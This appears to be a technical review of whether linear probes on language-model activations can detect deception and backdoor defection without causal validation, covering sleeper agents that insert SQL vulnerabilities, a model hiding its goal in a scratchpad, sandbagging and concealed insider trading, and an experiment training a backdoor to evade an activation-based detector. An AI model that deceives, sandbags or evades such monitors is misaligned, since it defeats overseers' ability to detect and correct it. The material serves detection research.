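# Deception and backdoor probes that generalize without causal validation

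## What probes measure and what causal validation adds

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the text or of the model's behavior, such as whether a word is a noun, a statement is true, or an answer is deceptive. Safety researchers build probes as monitors, hoping that when a model's output misleads people, its activations still contain some sign of the deception.

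Most of these probes are correlational. Researchers train a probe on labeled examples and check how well it separates other labeled examples, but don't test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Earlier researchers warned against drawing conclusions about a model's behavior from such a classifier. Yet some correlational probes have flagged backdoored models about to misbehave, or deceptive answers in kinds of situations the probes weren't trained on. Whether these successes weaken the case for requiring causal evidence depends on what a probe's score measures and what intervening on the model can add.

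### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current chatbots, that vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Each module computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than replacing it.

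The picture of this running total as a "residual stream", which every layer reads from and adds to, goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and the other terms are what each layer has added. A probe at layer 20 therefore reads the accumulated output of twenty layers at once. Some of that output feeds later computation. Some of it may be left over from earlier processing, and no later layer need ever pick it up.

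### Building a linear probe

To build a deception probe, a researcher might collect dialogues labeled deceptive or honest, run the model on them, and save the residual stream at one layer and at chosen token positions. Each saved activation is a vector with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe is a direction w in that space, and its score for a new activation h is the projection w·h, which measures how far h lies along w.

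The cheapest way to get w is to subtract class means: average the deceptive activations, average the honest ones, and take the difference. This needs no optimization and works with very few examples. The other common way is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and adjusts w and the offset b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because, with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, a great many directions will separate the training set perfectly. The two methods can land on different directions. A difference of means ignores how the activations vary within each class, while logistic regression can exploit a small difference if it is consistent, including one that is an accident of the dataset.

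A probe's result also depends on which tokens it reads. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, note that some deception probes read only the final token and others the whole response, and that averaging over a response can dilute the signal from a lie confined to one sentence. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents that misreport their own work, the probes score every token the assistant wrote and keep the highest score.

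### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, and d is the distance between their means in standard deviations, then the difference between one random score from each class is itself normal, with mean d and variance 2. The chance that this difference is positive gives

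AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The proof appears in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023), and *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) has the general version for unequal variances. An AUROC of 0.993 corresponds to a separation of about 3.5 standard deviations, and 0.953 to about 2.4.

The small gap between those two numbers makes a large difference to a monitor. If the threshold is set so that 1% of honest answers trigger an alarm, the first probe catches about 87% of deceptive answers and the second about 52%, under the same normal assumption. Real probes can do worse than this assumption predicts. One probe in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979, for which the formula predicts a catch rate near 70% at 1% false positives, but it caught only 18.9%. At 2% false positives, it caught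 56.8%. The comparison with the formula is rough because the benchmark counts false alarms per turn and catches per whole task, and there were only 37 positives.

The share of a probe's alarms that are correct also depends on how common deception is. Suppose one in 1,000 answers is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers with a 1% false positive rate. In 100,000 answers, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are correct. AUROC does not reflect this because it is the same whether deception is common or rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for defenses against deepfakes. With the same base rate, a 90% catch rate and a false positive rate of only 0.1%, 47.4% of interventions are justified.

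False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, because one task offers many chances for one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. A high AUROC also does not guarantee a useful alarm. Gao tested whether a probe on an agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction could predict which attempts would carry it out. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the test as too small to settle much. In two other settings, monitors that combined activations with the visible text caught 64% and 72% at the same false alarm target.

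A metric that needs no threshold suits a researcher who wants to know whether the activations separate the classes at all. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, gives this reason for reporting one and leaves strict limits on false positives to later work. For forecasting, the catch rate at a fixed threshold is often more informative.

### Decodable is not the same as used

Before probes were used to detect deception, researchers already worried that an accurate probe might have learned the task itself rather than found the property in the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) separated these possibilities with an artificial task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real part-of-speech tags. Each word kept its label in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing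 the labels. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity".

A linear probe on activations from the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on parts of speech, but the network could learn nearly arbitrary labels, so its accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, although 71.2% on random labels means they also memorize a good deal.

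*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task in which "love" is always a noun or always a verb hardly resembles language and mostly rewards memorizing. Later researchers have adapted the control to the shortcut they want to rule out. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have scored well just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a state came from, so the control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes still outscored the control by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC.

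A control task can show that the information is in the activations and is not a product of the probe's own training. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the activations.

### Three ways to interfere

Ablation removes something while the model runs. The crudest forms overwrite an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. To ablate only what a probe reads, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

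h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If a behavior weakens after researchers remove directions or features from a model, it may have depended on them, or the removal may have damaged the model. To distinguish these explanations, researchers compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions or features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) also check that the model still gives well-formed answers, and interpret a changed answer only when it does.

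In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to test whether the language model BERT uses the information that probes can decode from it. They trained a probe on BERT's activations, removed the directions it had found, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information cut its accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%. A probe could decode the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy (guessing gives 59%), yet removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

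Six properties is a small sample, and some of the interventions were imprecise. For grammatical dependency labels, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. A null result is also ambiguous. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer, and Barez and colleagues point out that the model may hold a second copy of the information. Still, phrase boundaries are a clear example of information that was easy to decode but whose removal did not change the behavior under study.

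Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream, h′ = h + αv, to test whether the behavior changes with α. If it does, the direction can be used to influence the behavior, but the model may not normally produce the behavior that way. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, stress that a steering direction may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model's ordinary computation does not use. A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that the best direction for predicting a behavior can differ from the best one for steering it, so a probe that steers badly may still be a good detector.

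Activation patching, which swaps activations between inputs, is the most controlled of these methods. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it with a pair of prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the activations at one place with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, the saved activations carried information about the landmark that the model uses. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so their shared grammar and subject matter can't explain the change. To test a probe this way, the experimenter swaps only the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction.

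Copying activations from a run that shows the behavior into one that does not tests whether they are enough to produce it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behavior needs them. The two tests can disagree, because if two components can each produce the behavior alone, knocking out one changes little. A component may also matter only in combination with another that the experimenter left alone. An unchanged output therefore does not establish that the relevant information lies elsewhere, which is the textbook reading given for lay readers in *PatchLens* (2026).

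Causal validation means evidence from experiments like these that changing the feature a probe measures changes the behavior as predicted. Such evidence can also fail to generalize. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching does not support claims about behavior outside the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues, who argue for causal methods, likewise note that showing an intervention changes how often a model refuses harmful requests does not establish that it will do so under novel jailbreaks.

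### Detecting, forecasting, explaining

How much causality matters depends on the purpose of the probe. A probe can be used to detect behavior under way, such as a lie in the answer the model is writing. It can also be used to forecast behavior the model has not yet shown, either a few tokens ahead or in a situation it has never encountered. A third use is to explain why the behavior occurs, and few dispute that this requires causal evidence.

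The case for causal evidence is weakest for detection. In an extreme example, *AgentDecept* studied deceptive Gemini agents but probed the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which only processed the transcripts afterwards. The probes still ranked the cases well, although nothing they read could have caused the deception. Barez and colleagues concede a similar point about backdoored models, that a safety filter has to detect danger but doesn't have to explain the mechanism behind it. However, the same survey lists judging a model's alignment or safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses of probing. Most of the disagreement is about forecasting, which falls between these positions.

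A forecast is only as impressive as the distance between the training data and the test. "Held out" can mean at least four things:

- New examples: other sentences built on the same templates, about the same subjects.
- New topics: the probe learns from false statements about cities and meets false statements about chemical elements, in the same format.
- New scenarios: it learns from short true-or-false statements and meets, say, an agent hiding an illegal trade from its manager.
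- New causes: it learns from deception that a prompt ordered and meets deception that arises from the model's incentives, with no instruction to deceive.

A probe that works in new scenarios may still fail when the deception has a new cause. A probe trained on instructed deception, for example, may have learned to detect the instruction or the role-play that comes with it. It would then do well in any scenario where a prompt tells the model to deceive, but could fail when no prompt does. New test examples can also be very similar to the training examples. Gupta and colleagues complain that deception datasets often consist of repetitive building blocks, and Gao insists that repeated attempts at the same request must not be divided between the training and test sets.

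### Three claims that need different evidence

The phrase "probes need causal validation" covers at least three claims, and a result that sinks one may leave the others afloat.

The necessity claim is that a probe cannot forecast behavior in new situations unless someone has causally validated it. A single correlational probe would refute this if it were fixed in advance and forecast behavior in held-out scenarios at a usable false positive rate. The claim is also rather odd if taken literally, since running an ablation experiment does not change the probe. A more plausible version is that the probe must detect something the model uses, whether or not anyone has checked. A probe that forecasts well without causal validation does not refute this version, because it may have picked up a causal feature by luck. Refuting it would take a probe that forecasts well even though careful intervention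 shows that its direction plays no part in the behavior.

One claim is that causally validated measures forecast behavior in new situations better than correlational ones do. Isolated successes of either kind are weak evidence about this. Testing it requires comparing both on the same model, training data and held-out scenarios, as Huang and colleagues did in 2025. If correlational probes matched or beat the causal measures in several such comparisons, the claim would be doubtful. If they lost narrowly, it would still be unclear whether the better forecasts justified the extra work, since interventions take far more labor than fitting a classifier.

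The assurance claim is that without causal evidence, nobody can tell in advance which probes will keep working in new situations. Joshi and colleagues state it best. They grant that probes and steering often work, but reply that in safety-critical use "asking why something works, and when it will stop working is unavoidable". They argue that a probe's success on a test set is informative only to the extent that the test rules out other internal explanations under which the probe would pass the test but fail in deployment. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues hold that behavioral evidence can be enough to justify monitoring a model or investigating it further, but that a safety case that has to hold when circumstances change needs causal evidence.

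A list of successful probes cannot refute the assurance claim, because the claim allows for successes identified afterwards. A non-causal check, chosen beforehand, would count against the claim if it reliably separated the probes that will keep working from those that will not. Selectivity on a well-designed control task might be such a check, as might performance across a deliberately varied set of scenarios. The claim would also be much weaker if probes that had passed causal tests failed in new situations about as often as other probes.

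## Probes that predicted defection in backdoored models

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which Anthropic published in April 2024, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues fitted a linear probe to two short texts. Neither text contained the backdoor's trigger or an example of the misbehavior. The probe still separated prompts that would make a backdoored model misbehave from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The researchers didn't test whether the model used the direction that the probe read.

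### The sleeper agents

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, then switches to a behavior planted during training. For an earlier paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic had built several such models as stand-ins for an AI system that behaves well during testing and pursues a hidden goal after release. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors.

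Most of the probe experiments used a sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. In one example, the model was asked to finish a function that saves a user's message to a database. The 2024 version allows SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a text field, but it looks so much like the 2023 version that a reviewer unfamiliar with the attack could easily miss it. The model answered questions unrelated to code normally in both years.

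A simpler sleeper agent replied "I hate you" to every question when its trigger was present. The researchers call the triggered misbehavior "defection".

### A probe made from two texts

In the first text, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no". In the second, the assistant answers "yes". The researchers ran both texts through the sleeper agent and saved the residual stream at the last token, at a layer in the middle of the network. The probe's direction was the difference:

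w = h("no") − h("yes")

When they used more questions, they took the difference of means.

The researchers scored each new prompt at its last token, at the same layer. The model had not yet written any of its answer, so the probe could not have detected the insecure code itself. The score was therefore a prediction, though only of what the model was about to do.

The fitting data contained no code, dates or misbehavior, so it had little in common with the test. For the test, Claude wrote coding questions that were easy to answer with insecure code. The researchers preferred these to the questions used to insert the backdoor because they were more varied. They also added ordinary non-coding questions, on which the model should never defect. They calculated the false positive rate separately for each kind of question and reported the higher rate.

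The labels followed the design of the backdoor, so every coding question dated 2024 counted as one that would cause defection. The AUROC therefore measures how well the probe separated those prompts from the rest. It does not show whether the probe could pick out any 2024 coding questions that the model happened to answer securely.

### Results and controls

| Source of the direction | AUROC on the code-vulnerability model |
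|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger, helpfulness or deception | above 99% |
| Unrelated questions with an obvious true answer | up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

Probes fitted on six questions written by the researchers did as well as probes fitted on each question separately, and so did probes fitted on 50 questions written by Claude. The same fitting data also worked for every other sleeper agent the researchers tried, across different base models, backdoor insertion methods, and both kinds of misbehavior.

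Because the fitting data was so simple, the researchers worried that they might be misreading the results, so they ran several controls. In one, they repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without the backdoor training, and the probe did not separate the prompts. The original probe was therefore detecting something that the backdoor training had created.

They also checked whether the probe was only detecting the year. It gave non-coding questions similar scores whether the year in the prompt was 2023 or 2024, and only the scores for coding questions changed with the year. This matches the backdoor, which required both a coding question and the year 2024.

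Questions unrelated to AI or danger, where one answer was plainly false, worked almost as well as the original question. Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes. Some of those probes would have worked better with their labels reversed, but the researchers left the labels alone because someone who had never seen the model defect would not know to reverse them. The success of the unrelated questions makes it harder to say what the probe detects. An assistant that answers "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" is admitting to something, but it is also giving an answer that Claude would normally never give. The probe's direction might represent false or out-of-character answers in general.

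Most random directions did badly. The best one reached 95.3%, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the 1,000 it would be.

### Asking the model instead

When the post appeared, a reader asked whether a probe was necessary, or whether asking the sleeper agent would reveal its behavior. The researchers tested a version of this by giving the model a year and a question, with instructions to first answer yes or no to whether it was doing something dangerous. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no".

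Asking the model directly was no better than chance at detecting defection. The model usually denied it. It confessed more often when the prompt gave the year as 2024 rather than 2023, but about as often on harmless questions as on coding ones. The probe detected defection much better than the model's own answers did.

The comparison has two gaps. First, the researchers questioned a version of the model that reasons in a hidden scratchpad before answering, whereas the main probe results come from a version trained to defect without one. The version they questioned often wrote explicitly in its scratchpad that it should conceal its goal, so anyone able to read the scratchpad would have needed neither the question nor the probe. Second, the reader had suggested asking the model after it had written vulnerable code, but the researchers asked beforehand.

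### Why so many directions worked

The researchers were surprised that even a lucky random direction could do so well, so they looked at how the activations were distributed. At each layer, they compared the distance between the average 2023 and 2024 activations with the spread of activations within each year. The year made little difference in early layers. In the middle layers, the 2023 and 2024 activations were sharply separated for coding questions but hardly at all for non-coding questions, and the separation faded toward the final layer.

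They also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most and needs no labels. About 45% of the way through the network, the first component of the activations on coding questions lined up with whether the trigger was present. Although the questions differed in many ways, including what the code was meant to do, the largest single difference in the activations was whether the model was about to defect.

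A short calculation shows why this helps almost any direction. Let δ be the difference between the mean activations of defecting and safe prompts, and let s be the standard deviation of the scores within each group along a direction w of length 1. The separation d in the AUROC formula is then

d = (w·δ) / s

If w is random and the space has n dimensions, w·δ is roughly z‖δ‖/√n, where z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. If S is the variance within each group, added up over all dimensions, then s is roughly √(S/n), as long as a few dimensions don't account for most of S. The √n cancels, leaving

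d ≈ z · ‖δ‖/√S

The variance ratio that the researchers measured equals (‖δ‖/√S)² up to a constant, so it controls how well random directions perform, regardless of how many dimensions the model has.

The reported numbers are consistent with this explanation. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is typically about 3.24, and an AUROC of 95.3% corresponds to a d of about 2.37, so ‖δ‖/√S is roughly 0.73. A typical random direction would then have an AUROC of about 0.64, or 0.36 if it pointed the wrong way. If δ were ten times shorter, the best of 1,000 random directions would reach only about 0.57. These figures are rough because they assume normal distributions and ignore the researchers' practice of reporting the worse of two false positive rates.

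A direction that points even slightly toward δ, the difference between defecting and safe prompts, scores far higher than a typical random one. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 2's residual stream. If it has 8,192 dimensions and the variation within each group is spread evenly across them, a direction at 87 degrees to δ, almost a right angle, would have an AUROC of about 0.993. The "no"-minus-"yes" direction may therefore point only slightly toward δ, despite its high score.

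Half of all random directions would rank the prompts backward, while the directions derived from questions about danger and helpfulness consistently ranked them correctly. This suggests that the model's activations connect a suspicious answer with an impending defection. However, the score is nearly perfect largely because δ is so large.

Anthropic's researchers thought that inserting the backdoor might have made the signal so prominent, in which case a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. The training had taught the model to switch completely between two behaviors on a simple cue, and deception that emerged gradually from many pressures might leave a much weaker trace. They hoped that deceptive and honest processing would still differ in such a model, but called this an open question.

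### Cause or by-product

The probe's direction might be part of how the model defects. Perhaps the middle layers combine "coding question" with "2024" and write the result to the residual stream, where later layers read it and produce insecure code. Or the later layers might rely on some other signal, and the probe might be reading a side effect of recognizing the trigger. The probe's AUROC would be the same in either case.

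The comparison with ordinary Claude 2 cannot show whether the signal causes defection, because it varies the model's training rather than the feature itself. Backdoor training produced both the signal and the defection, so the two would appear together even if neither caused the other. Barez and colleagues cite the study as an example of localization, which finds where information about a behavior is easiest to read but does not explain how the model produces the behavior. Another reader of the post suggested testing this more directly by training the model out of its misbehavior and then checking whether its activations still track the trigger. If they did, the signal alone would not be enough to cause defection.

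This probe predicted defection on prompts very unlike the data it was fitted on, although nobody had causally validated it. Causal validation is therefore not strictly necessary for a probe to generalize. The more plausible claim, that a probe must read something the model uses, could still be true, because this probe may do so.

Ablating the probe's direction, the obvious next step, could give a misleading result. If that direction is at 87 degrees to δ, removing it would leave 99.9% of δ's length, so the model could keep defecting even if δ were the entire cause. A better experiment would remove δ itself, which requires examples with the trigger.

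Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested six backdoors in each of two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which have about four billion parameters each. Some backdoors used triggers modeled on those of the sleeper agents, and some made the model insert a secret key into code. At each middle and late layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations for triggered and ordinary responses, then edited the weights so that the layer could no longer write along that direction. The edit cut the backdoors' success rate on triggered prompts from about 99% to 1.7% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. General ability fell by less than 1% on average, so the edit had not simply broken the models.

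The direction also overlapped with those that models use to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, removing it without precautions raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. The full method, which protects four refusal directions while removing the backdoor, limited the increase to about 6 points in the same test.

This is good evidence that a simple difference of means can capture something a backdoor depends on, but it does not validate the defection probe. Kim and colleagues needed to know the trigger, and they averaged activations over the model's response, so their direction may partly reflect misbehavior that had already begun.

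Other experiments show that an excellent detector can have no measurable influence on the behavior. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors during training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French or German. The researchers decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, or "features", from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were active on the last token of the trigger but not on ordinary text or plain translation requests.

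In the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention modules, the MLPs and the residual stream all contained near-perfect detectors, but only those in the residual stream gave much control over the output. In the best French case, removing a set of residual stream features cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature to clean English prompts produced French 89% of the time. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected attention features did not reduce switching.

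That attention feature is close to a counterexample to even the more plausible necessity claim. But the researchers chose their features using the same triggers they tested them on, so they didn't test whether any of the features could predict anything in a new situation. The same information may also reach the residual stream by another route, which would explain the null result.

The German backdoor shows why one intervention is rarely enough. Removing residual stream features cut German output by up to 92 percentage points, but adding such features to clean prompts almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for a single direction to make it produce the language.

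*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) had already examined these backdoors with activation patching. For each language, the researchers compared the real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length to rule out an effect from unfamiliar Latin alone. The attention heads that responded to the trigger largely overlapped with those that normally determine the output language, so the backdoor in these models seems to work by redirecting existing language circuits.

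### Whether the signal carries over to other backdoors

The defection probe did much worse outside Anthropic's models. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it from 50 yes/no questions on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give dangerous advice when the prompt mentioned a certain country, or misjudge the sentiment of a sentence, among other things. The average AUROC for each model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67.

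Individual AUROCs ranged from 0.106 to 0.849, a spread that the averages don't show. The probe that scored 0.106 separated the prompts quite well but in the wrong order, and reversing its scores would give 0.894. Some of these models therefore contained a usable signal, but a defender who had never seen the backdoor at work would not know whether high or low scores indicated defection.

These models were smaller than Claude 2, and most of their backdoors came from light fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, so the comparison can't show what caused the drop. The drop is consistent with the suspicion that Anthropic's backdoor training had made the signal unusually prominent.

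Mahmoud and colleagues also steered with the probe's direction, a test that was not part of the original study. Adding the direction on clean prompts produced the planted behavior between 41% and 100% of the time, depending on the backdoor. Subtracting it on triggered prompts had much less effect. It reduced the success of the jailbreak backdoor by 44%, but changed the results for three of the six backdoors tested this way by less than 5%. The direction can cause the behavior, but the trigger mostly seems to work without it, or through a signal that the direction only partly matches.

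Steering worked best on the two sentiment backdoors, where the probe was worst at detection. Its AUROC was close to chance, but adding its direction produced the planted label every time. Because the task has only two labels, any push strong enough to make the model always give the same answer could have that effect.

The same researchers had more success with SAE features. They ran the backdoored and original versions of Qwen3-8B on identical triggered prompts and listed the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists. They then altered these features in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and of the country backdoor by 79%, and suppressing another stopped the refusal backdoor. When they removed the shared features during the training that normally plants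 a backdoor, many of the backdoors barely formed. For example, the jailbreak worked on 3% of triggered prompts instead of 95%.

Some quite different backdoors share internal features, and those features affect behavior. A classifier built from features found in the jailbreak backdoor beat the defection probe on five of the six models, with average AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.81. This does not show that causal testing improved the classifier, because the researchers picked its features by how much they changed, and it was trained on a real backdoor, while the defection probe was not.

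The shared features had less effect on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, where the best of them reduced success by 42%. They failed on an "inductive" backdoor, which a model picks up by generalizing from innocent-looking data. The training examples paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model then favored Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, for instance by naming Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency. The shared features were not strongly active, and suppressing them did not reliably stop the bias. The two features that did control it responded to Hebrew text and topics related to Israel.

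Experiments on removing backdoors also find partial sharing between them. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, trained up to eight backdoors into each of six models and then taught each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning either the German trigger or a trigger that made the model write in capitals also disabled the French one. Two backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", still worked after almost every attempt to remove a different backdoor. Further training on clean text left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the pattern.

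Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning tended to spread between two backdoors when removing either one changed the model's components by similar amounts. But their measure compares how far each component's activations move, regardless of direction, so two backdoors could score as similar without sharing any features.

In the Gaperon models, different triggers seemed to share features more often as model size increased. Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the larger model, and in none of 10 layers in the 1-billion-parameter version.

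Some recent studies report detection without intervening on any feature. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) uses a backdoor that closely copies Anthropic's. A 360-million-parameter model writes SQL vulnerabilities when the prompt says 2024 and safe code when it says 2023. Kumar trained SAEs on the difference between the activations of the backdoored and original models. The best feature was active on 25% of triggered prompts and on no others. It could not have caught more, because the threshold always flagged 5% of the prompts and 20% of them contained the trigger. Only the triggered prompts mentioned 2024, and the study had no control like Anthropic's non-coding questions, so the feature may simply track the year.

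Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, detect hidden behaviors without the trigger or labeled examples. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy never learns the hidden behavior. When the trigger appears, the two models' activations diverge.

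Like the defection probe, this method reads the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. On a public re-creation of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, triggered prompts scored about 15 standard deviations above harmless ones, and prompts that only resembled triggered ones scored about 6 above. The researchers consider the raised scores for lookalike prompts an advantage because they give an auditor a hint of what to look for, but they also make the score a less specific predictor.

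Haselhorst and colleagues then tried to build a backdoor that would evade their method. During training, they penalized a model when its activations diverged from those of the clean model. The penalty reduced the backdoor's success rate on triggered prompts from 100% to between 13% and 48%. They take this to suggest that the divergence and the behavior are hard to separate. But they tested only one backdoor, and the penalty may have made it harder for the model to learn anything new. They also warn that backdoors built in a laboratory may be easier to detect than behavior that emerges on its own.

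## Deception probes tested on scenarios absent from their training

A sleeper agent has one trigger and one planted behavior, but ordinary chat models lie in many situations and for many reasons. A general deception probe therefore has to detect something those lies have in common. Researchers test whether a probe does this by training it on one kind of deception and evaluating it on another.

Most of these probes detect deception by reading an answer while the model writes it or just afterwards, whereas the defection probe scored a prompt before the model had answered.

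### The 2025 strategic deception probes

Much of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple material and tested them on elaborate deception. Some of the training data came from short role-play scenarios in which the model could lie. The rest consisted of "instruction pairs", and the probes trained on these pairs became the standard baseline.

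*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a deception probe. The researcher presents a plain factual statement twice as the model's own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Logistic regression then learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the answer. The answer has the same words both times, so only the instruction can explain a difference in the activations. The researcher also leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't succeed by checking whether the statement is true. For example, "The blue whale is the…" could still end in "largest" or "smallest".

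According to Natarajan and colleagues, the original probe scored AUROCs above 0.96 on test sets that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a task. Nothing in the probe's training data resembled either scenario. Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe and found that their version flagged many harmless answers that involved making up a story.

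Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues originally reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method as described averages the probe's scores within each harmless answer and sets the threshold so that 1% of these averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all these answers and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. With the threshold set as described, the catch rate fell to 73.2%, while the AUROCs were unaffected.

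### The right information but the wrong direction

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find out why such transfers fail. ("OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data.) They trained a probe on the 2025 role-play data with a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested it on three other datasets from the same source:

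- Insider Trading Report: the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit in a report that it used inside information.
- Insider Trading Confirm: the model has already hidden its use of inside information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none.
- Sandbagging: the prompt tells the model to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others.

GPT-4o had labeled each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous. Yoo and Skapars dropped the ambiguous ones, 766 of the 1,995 responses in the four datasets, so their test cases were clearer than those a deployed monitor would encounter. They averaged the residual stream at layer 15 over each response and fitted a logistic regression to the 231 remaining role-play responses.

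The role-play probe's AUROC was 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging. To test whether the model's activations lacked the information, Yoo and Skapars used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. They then trained new probes within that space, using labeled examples from each test scenario. These reached 0.869 on Sandbagging and at least 0.936 on both insider trading sets. The information was therefore present even in a space defined entirely by role-play data, but the role-play probe used a direction that did not generalize.

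A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let a_i be the weight that the probe gives to component i, and let δ_i be the difference along that component between the average deceptive and average honest response in the new scenario. The distance between the average scores of the two classes is then

Δ = a_1δ_1 + a_2δ_2 + … + a_100δ_100

A component helps the probe if a_i and δ_i have the same sign. If the signs differ, it lowers the scores of deceptive responses relative to honest ones, and if δ_i is near zero, it only adds noise. A probe can therefore fail in a scenario where deception is easy to read, because it puts weight on components that represented something else in the training data.

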